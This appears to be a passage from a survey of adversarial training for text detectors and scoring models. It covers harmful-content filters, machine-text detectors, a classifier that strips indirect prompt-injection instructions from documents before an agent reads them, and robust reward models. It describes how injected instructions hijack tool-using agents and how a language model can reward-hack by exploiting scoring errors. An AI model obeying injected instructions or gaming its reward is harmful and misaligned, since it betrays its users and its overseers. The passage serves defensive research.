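FreeLB improved clean accuracy on all four datasets, but under attack it was less accurate than the undefended model on two of them. On CSQA, where each question has five possible answers, its accuracy was close to chance. Abouzaid and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between continuous perturbations in training and discrete edits in the attack. Their explanation fits the weak premise of the original argument, but they don't test it, which they could have done by trying a larger $\epsilon$, as in FreeLB++.

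The figures may also be unreliable. The undefended model scored higher on HotpotQA under attack than on clean text, which shouldn't happen if an attack only alters texts to cause errors. Under the paper's definitions, accuracy and attack success rate should add up to 100% for models that answer every question, but they add up to 110% for FreeLB on FEVER.

The hybrid combines the geometric defence with two others that can withhold an answer. One does so when the model's next-word prediction is unusually uncertain, and the other trains the model to mark its answers as sure or unsure. A small network selects which of the three to use for each input. On the inputs it answered, the hybrid's accuracy under attack was 89.4% for FEVER and 94.1% for SIQA, but it withheld answers on 81.1% and 96.8% of inputs. It therefore answered only about 17% of all attacked FEVER inputs and 3% of those from SIQA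 correctly, compared with 67.3% and 65.0% for FreeLB.

The hybrid may be the better choice when a person can review the texts it refuses to label, since it gave far fewer wrong answers. For a classifier that must label every text, the geometric defence is the fairer comparison with FreeLB because it never refused. It scored higher than FreeLB under attack on all four datasets.

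## Detectors and scoring models that face an adversary

Most of the objectives described so far treat all labels alike, so training perturbs favourable and unfavourable reviews equally. Spammers, however, rewrite spam to pass as ordinary mail, and hardly anyone does the reverse. A spam filter therefore needs adversarial examples of spam only, and this changes which errors the trained classifier makes.

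### An adversary on one side

Let label 1 mean harmful and label 0 harmless. The inner maximisation then covers only the harmful texts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\Bigg[\sum_{n:\,y_n=0} -\log p(0\mid s_n;\theta) \;+ \sum_{n:\,y_n=1}\;\max_{\|r\|\le\epsilon} -\log p(1\mid s_n+r;\theta)\Bigg].$$

Suppose the one-word text at $(1.0, 0.5)$ in the running example is harmful, a second text at $(-1.0, -0.5)$ is harmless, and the classifier has a bias $b$ that starts at zero. If training perturbed both texts, symmetry would keep the best bias at zero. If it perturbs only the harmful one, with $\epsilon = 0.5$, the loss is 0.474 on the harmful text and 0.313 on the harmless one. With the weights held fixed, the sum of the losses is lowest at $b = 0.25$, where both are 0.387. This moves the decision boundary a quarter of the way towards the harmless text. A different harmless text that previously scored −0.1 would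 now score 0.15, and the detector would flag it.

One-sided training therefore tends to increase false alarms as it improves robustness, and overall accuracy can remain high despite them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and a detector flags 90 of these along with 1% of the harmless ones. Its accuracy is 98.9%, but 99 of the 189 messages it flags are harmless. Detectors need separate figures for harmful texts missed under attack and for false alarms on unaltered text.

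The attacker's motives also limit the edits. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* points out that an attacker has no reason to change a harmful post that already passes the detector, and gains nothing by replacing a blocked post with a harmless one. He therefore wants to preserve the label, an incentive that is absent from automatic synonym attacks. The argument is weaker for a toned-down post, which may still serve his purpose even though people would disagree about its label.

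### Filtering a story generator

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), an early case of one-sided adversarial training, Ziegler and colleagues trained a filter for a language model that continues stories. Given three sentences of a story, the model writes one more, and the filter should reject any continuation in which a character is injured. They counted an error as catastrophic only if the filter accepted such a continuation.

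False alarms do little harm here, because the generator can write another continuation. Ziegler and colleagues could therefore set a very strict threshold without noticeably lowering the quality of the accepted text. Few other detectors can be this strict. When a moderation system deletes a harmless post, for example, it can't generate a replacement.

One study trained a classifier against three kinds of adversary: people working unaided, automatic paraphrasing, and people using a rewriting tool. It measured robustness by the time a person needed to find a failure. Adversarial training tripled this time for people without tools and doubled it, from 13 to 26 minutes, for people with the tool. Performance on ordinary continuations didn't change.

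This measure gives a better idea of an attacker's effort than an attack success rate does, but it also shows that the filter was far from reliable. Half an hour is a small obstacle if one failure is a catastrophe. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that ran the project, later added a note to its announcement saying that the tone had been too positive for "somewhat weak results".

### Machine-written and harmful text

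Detectors of machine-written text face an adversary who rewrites a language model's output to look human. Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, trained such a detector from few labelled examples. At each step a language model rewrites a training text $x$ into $\tilde x$, and the classifier minimises

$$-\log p(y\mid x;\theta) - \alpha\log p(\text{machine}\mid\tilde x;\theta),$$

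where $\alpha$ reduces the weight of the adversarial term.

Duan and colleagues reduce the weight $\alpha$ of the adversarial term because every rewrite is labelled machine-written, even a rewrite of a human text. Suppose the training set has 32 human and 32 machine-written texts. Rewriting each text once adds 64 machine-written texts, so that class carries three times the weight of the human class at $\alpha = 1$ and 1.5 times at $\alpha = 0.25$. Duan and colleagues argue that without this reduction, the imbalance would destabilise training and teach the classifier quirks of the rewrites. When all adversarial examples have the same label, $\alpha$ also sets the balance between the classes, and too high a value leads to more human writers being accused of using a machine.

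REACT adds a second loss on the classifier's internal vectors for $x$ and $\tilde x$. This loss pulls the two vectors together if the texts have the same label and pushes them apart if the labels differ. The rewriting model also improves during training. A second classifier, trained to imitate the detector, selects the most human-looking and most machine-looking texts collected so far as examples for the next rewrite.

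Across four datasets and four sizes of training set, REACT had an average F1 score of 93.7, compared with 88.8 for the next best detector. Four rewriting attacks succeeded against REACT 10.0% of the time on average, 3.7 percentage points less often than against the best rival in each setting. These results combine the effects of the weighting, the vector loss and the rewriter, so the contribution of down-weighting can't be isolated from them. REACT's advantage also varied with the dataset and the amount of training data. On unaltered text from RAID, one of the four datasets, Fast-DetectGPT, which relies on statistical signals and needs little or no labelled data, reached 86.4% accuracy. REACT reached 79.3% with the smallest training set and overtook Fast-DetectGPT only at the third of the four sizes.

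Social media platforms need detectors that withstand many kinds of edit at once, from changed characters to rewritten sentences. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* collects earlier results in which language-model rewriting fooled a misinformation detector on 15.7% of attempts and a hate-speech detector on 90.7%. The studies used different data and attacks, so the detectors can't be ranked by these figures, but the results suggest that a single test of robustness is inadequate.

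The paper's own detector uses a language model to reword each submitted post in several ways while keeping its meaning. Several classifiers score every version, and another network sets the weight of each score in the final average. Adversarial training alternates between the classifiers and the weighting network, using separate data for each. If both were trained on the same texts, the weights would overstate the classifiers' reliability. The paper reports better accuracy under attack when detecting hate speech, rumours and extremist content. Averaging helps only if the classifiers are right about most of the reworded versions, so it protects better against a wording that happens to fool them than against an idea they don't recognise as harmful.

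### Malicious instructions inside documents

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a calendar or a banking service. It reads web pages and emails that other people control, and some of these contain instructions meant to hijack it, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) trained a small classifier to find sentences containing such instructions and remove them before the agent reads the document.

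A pretrained encoder, which stays frozen, turns any piece of text into a vector $\phi$ of 1,024 numbers. For sentence $j$ of document $d$ and user request $q$, the classifier receives two such vectors end to end:

$$x_j = \big[\;\phi(d_j)\;,\;\; \phi(q,d) - \phi(q,d_{-j})\;\big],$$

where $d_{-j}$ is the document without that sentence. The first part describes the sentence alone, and the second describes what it adds to the request and the rest of the document. "Send the payment today" may be exactly what the user asked about or an obvious intrusion, and only the context can tell. Training changes only a network with two hidden layers that sits on top of these vectors. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood, weighted so that the rare malicious sentences count as much as the harmless ones.

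Adversarial training then minimises $\alpha L_{\text{adv}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{orig}}$. Here $\alpha$ weights the adversarial loss, whereas in Goodfellow and colleagues' average it weighted the clean loss. Liu and colleagues compared two sources of adversarial examples and applied both only to malicious sentences.

- In the first, one signed gradient step perturbs $x_j$ against the current classifier. Each coordinate may move by up to a quarter of the average absolute value in its part of the vector. The result need not match any sentence.
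- In the second, a language model paraphrases each malicious instruction in seven styles, up to three times per style. It does this once, before training, and without consulting the classifier.

The tests paired the detector with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older model, on two sets of tasks. AgentDojo has fairly short tasks, and examples from it guided the synthetic training data. AgentDyn has longer tasks with unfamiliar tools. Clean utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks, so it falls when the detector deletes sentences the agent needs. In the adaptive attack, another language model revises the malicious instruction several times based on how the defended agent responds.

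Without any defence, adaptive attacks succeeded in 52.5% of cases on AgentDojo and 35.1% on AgentDyn. The detector reduced these rates to 8.0% and 8.6% without adversarial training, but clean utility fell from 65.8% to 57.6% on AgentDojo and from 46.7% to 36.7% on AgentDyn. Testing with adaptive attacks mattered because PIGuard, an existing detector, stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo but let 26.7% of adaptive ones through.

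The table shows the effect of adding adversarial training for eight of the nine positive values of $\alpha$ that Liu and colleagues tried. Each cell gives clean utility, then adaptive attack success, both in percent.

| $\alpha$ | AgentDojo, perturbed vectors | AgentDojo, paraphrases | AgentDyn, perturbed vectors | AgentDyn, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.6 / 8.0 | 57.6 / 8.0 | 36.7 / 8.6 | 36.7 / 8.6 |
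| 0.001 | 58.3 / 7.6 | 58.8 / 8.1 | 27.3 / 10.7 | 27.8 / 10.4 |
| 0.0025 | 59.4 / 7.6 | 58.8 / 8.1 | 27.3 / 10.1 | 26.1 / 10.5 |
| 0.005 | 57.7 / 6.6 | 57.1 / 6.6 | 26.3 / 8.1 | 26.7 / 8.3 |
| 0.01 | 49.4 / 4.2 | 50.5 / 3.8 | 24.7 / 6.9 | 26.1 / 6.5 |
| 0.05 | 44.0 / 2.1 | 41.7 / 0.0 | 7.0 / 2.9 | 3.3 / 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 44.0 / 1.9 | 24.6 / 0.0 | 6.7 / 2.4 | 0.0 / 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 44.0 / 1.5 | 23.2 / 0.0 | 5.3 / 1.7 | 0.0 / 1.3 |
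| 0.4 | 41.5 / 2.1 | 20.5 / 0.0 | 5.0 / 2.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 |

On AgentDojo, a weight of 0.005 lowered attack success by 1.4 points with almost no loss of utility. Halving attack success lowered utility by 7 or 8 points, and eliminating it lowered utility by 16. That 16-point loss is more than a quarter of the tasks that the agent had been completing, though Liu and colleagues call it modest. The tradeoff was much worse on AgentDyn, where the agent could do almost nothing with $\alpha = 0.05$ and completed no tasks with paraphrases at 0.1. Attacks had little chance of succeeding at these settings because the agent never saw most of its documents.

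The cost also varied by domain. The next table compares the original detector with the one trained on paraphrases at $\alpha = 0.05$.

| Domain | Clean utility | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Banking (AgentDojo) | 56.2% → 56.2% | 5.6% → 0.0% |
| Slack (AgentDojo) | 66.7% → 57.1% | 14.3% → 0.0% |
| Travel (AgentDojo) | 50.0% → 11.7% | 4.3% → 0.0% |
| GitHub (AgentDyn) | 50.0% → 5.0% | 8.3% → 4.3% |
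| Shopping (AgentDyn) | 20.0% → 0.0% | 3.3% → 0.0% |
| Daily life (AgentDyn) | 40.0% → 5.0% | 14.0% → 0.7% |

In banking, the extra security did not reduce the agent's utility. On GitHub, it reduced utility by nine tenths, and half of the previously successful attacks still worked. Unfamiliar text can't fully explain the loss, because utility also collapsed on travel tasks, even though the training data was partly modeled on them. Liu and colleagues conclude that $\alpha$ should be tuned on each deployment's own tasks.

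Adversarial training starts from a trained classifier that already fits the original sentences, so the loss on those sentences has little gradient left. The adversarial term therefore probably determines much of each update even at a weight of 0.01, which would explain why such small weights have such large effects.

The first rows for AgentDyn need a different explanation, because a weight of 0.001 should change almost nothing, yet utility fell by 9 points and attacks succeeded more often. The $\alpha = 0$ row is the original classifier without further training. A better control would have trained it for three more epochs on the original loss alone. Noise may also contribute. Raising the detection threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 makes the detector delete fewer sentences and should help the agent, but average clean utility on AgentDyn dropped from 36.7% to 23.3%. Utility in each AgentDyn domain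 moves in steps of 5 points, which suggests that each domain has only about 20 tasks.

### What the matching trade-offs show

Up to $\alpha = 0.01$, training on perturbed vectors, which may correspond to no text, protected the agent against rewritten instructions about as well as training on paraphrases did. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign that other adversarial training methods, including certified defences, could work against prompt injection.

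The result refutes the view that a perturbation must match a text to be useful, but it doesn't show that the perturbed vectors resemble those of paraphrases. The two kinds of training could also give similar results because both make the classifier flag sentences more readily, much as the bias did in the running example. Lowering the detection threshold has the same effect and requires no training. On AgentDojo, a threshold of 0.25 gave 59.6% utility and 7.3% attack success, close to the adversarially trained detectors with small $\alpha$. On AgentDyn, it gave 18.3% utility and 6.9% attack success, while perturbed vectors at $\alpha = 0.01$ reached the same attack success with 24.7% utility. Adversarial training therefore seems to do more than move the threshold, but Liu and colleagues tried only three thresholds, and the difference could be noise.

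The paraphrases were also a weak standard of comparison, because nobody selected them to fool the classifier. Matching them is easier than matching the regenerated adversarial texts of A2T or HotFlip, which did better than embedding perturbations in some earlier experiments. At larger weights, the two sources also gave different results. Paraphrases eliminated adaptive attacks on AgentDojo at $\alpha = 0.05$, with 41.7% utility. Perturbed vectors never eliminated them, and at $\alpha = 0.4$ they let 2.1% of attacks through with about the same utility, 41.5%. Raising the weight on paraphrases beyond 0.05 only lowered utility, to between 19% and 25%.

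The perturbations here also differ from those in the rest of the literature on text. They change a sentence's finished vector before it enters a small network, whereas Miyato and colleagues perturbed word embeddings that a whole encoder then processed. A certified defence for a box around $x_j$ would cover a paraphrase only if the paraphrase's vector fell inside the box. The same weak assumption limits embedding perturbations as a defence against word substitution.

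### Scores instead of labels

Some models that face an adversary rank texts instead of labelling them. Besides rerankers and reward models, they include retrievers, which search a large collection for passages relevant to a query. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin trained all three with a softmax cross-entropy. For a query with one relevant passage $x^+$ among candidates $x_1,\dots,x_m$, the loss is

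$$-\log\frac{e^{f(x^+)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^m e^{f(x_j)/T}},$$

where $f$ is the model's score and $T$ is a constant called the temperature.

This is a negative log-likelihood in which the candidates take the place of the labels. The fraction is the probability the model gives the correct candidate. In training, retrievers and rerankers choose among eight passages, and reward models choose between a preferred and a rejected response. With two candidates and $T = 1$, the probability is $\sigma(f(x^+) - f(x^-))$, so a preferred response with a score of 1.0 and a rejected one with a score of 0 give a loss of 0.313, as in the one-word example. Retrievers use $T = 0.01$ because their scores are cosines between −1 and 1, and with $T = 1$ the relevant passage could never get a probability above 0.51.

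The adversary wants a bad text to score higher, so an edit that lowers its score is no threat. Tamber and colleagues express this with a squared hinge penalty, which they add to the loss for each altered version $x'$ of a text $x$:

$$\lambda\,\max\big(0,\; f(x') - f(x)\big)^2.$$

If an edit raises a rejected response's score from 0 to 0.5, the penalty is $0.25\lambda$; if it lowers the score to −0.5, the penalty is zero. The penalty applies to random character and word edits, word swaps chosen by HotFlip's estimate, and inserted sentences unrelated to the text. If the query is pasted into an irrelevant passage, a similar penalty keeps that passage's score below the relevant passage's. Like the KL term of virtual adversarial training, the first penalty needs no label, but it applies only to score increases. A good answer with a few typing errors may therefore lose score without any penalty.

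They also trained with PGD, taking one gradient step on the embeddings from a random start, and with the hinge penalties and PGD combined. The table gives attack success rates, with the average number of editing steps in brackets. An attack could take up to 512 steps and try 256 candidates at each step. A failed attack counts as 512 steps.

| Model and training | Character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps by a language model | Inserted sentences |
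|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Reward model, PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Reward model, edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Reward model, insertions | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Reward model, combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |
| Retriever, ordinary | 99.7% (63) | 100% (16) | 100% (34) | 31.2% |
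| Retriever, PGD | 98.6% (80) | 100% (17) | 100% (36) | 28.2% |
| Retriever, insertions | 99.3% (64) | 100% (16) | 100% (34) | 10.2% |
| Retriever, combined | 93.5% (163) | 100% (24) | 100% (44) | 10.4% |

Combined training helped reward models most. It cut the success rate of character and word edits by about a third and almost eliminated successful sentence insertions, which were already rare. PGD alone changed both success rates only slightly. For retrievers, the swap attacks still succeeded every time but took more steps after training (24 instead of 16 for gradient-guided swaps). The trained retriever would have looked much more robust under a smaller step limit, as Tamber and colleagues show by repeating one attack with fewer steps and candidates.

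Some of the successes in the table are not errors by the model. Hundreds of replacements by a language model can move a passage towards the topic of the query or improve a rejected response. Tamber and colleagues concede that some score increases after single swaps of this kind may be justified. That could account for part of the persistent 97%, though hardly for the random character edits.

### Edits and insertions

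Training against one kind of attack often did not protect against another. Training rerankers on inserted sentences cut the success rate of that attack from 21.1% to 0.2%, but the success rate of character and word edits rose slightly, from 94.2% to 96.2%. Training on edits lowered the success rate of edits to 75.6% but raised that of inserted sentences to 23.0%.

The structure of PGD gives a reason to expect this. PGD perturbs the embeddings of words already in the text, so the perturbed text has the same length as the original. Inserting a sentence makes the text longer, so no ball around the original embeddings contains the result, however large $\epsilon$ is. Many word-substitution methods share this limit, including the interval bounds of Jia and colleagues.

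Reward models were a partial exception. Training them on insertions also reduced the success rate of character and word edits from 93.3% to 85.0%, a larger reduction than PGD achieved. Tamber and colleagues don't establish why reward models differ. Their solution is to train on several kinds of alteration together, which gave the broadest protection, although training on one kind sometimes worked slightly better against that kind. Among three released reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, inserted sentences succeeded more often against the larger models, so a larger model does not substitute for this training.

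### A language model as the adversary

A reward model also faces an adversary in normal use. Developers train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and the language model can learn to exploit scoring errors instead of giving better answers, a problem called reward hacking. Developers usually limit it by penalizing the KL divergence between the language model and its starting version during training.

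Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an ordinary reward model and with adversarially trained (robust) ones, then used another language model to judge the answers. With the weaker KL penalty, the judge preferred answers from the model trained with the stronger version of the robust reward model in 46.5% of comparisons and answers from the model trained with the ordinary one in 42.5%, with the rest tied. With the stronger KL penalty, the figures were 45.8% and 38.9%. Both differences are statistically significant but small. Training with either kind of reward model improved on the original Llama by more than the difference between the two trained models.

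The models trained with robust reward models also tended to stay closer to their starting version, which fits the idea that they had fewer errors to exploit. The most strongly trained reward model had a higher loss on ordinary development data than the one without adversarial training, yet it produced the better language model. Robustness therefore seems to matter here in addition to accuracy on a fixed test set. This evidence is limited because a single language model scored the text, and it may reward some of the same superficial features. Human comparisons would settle whether the answers had improved.
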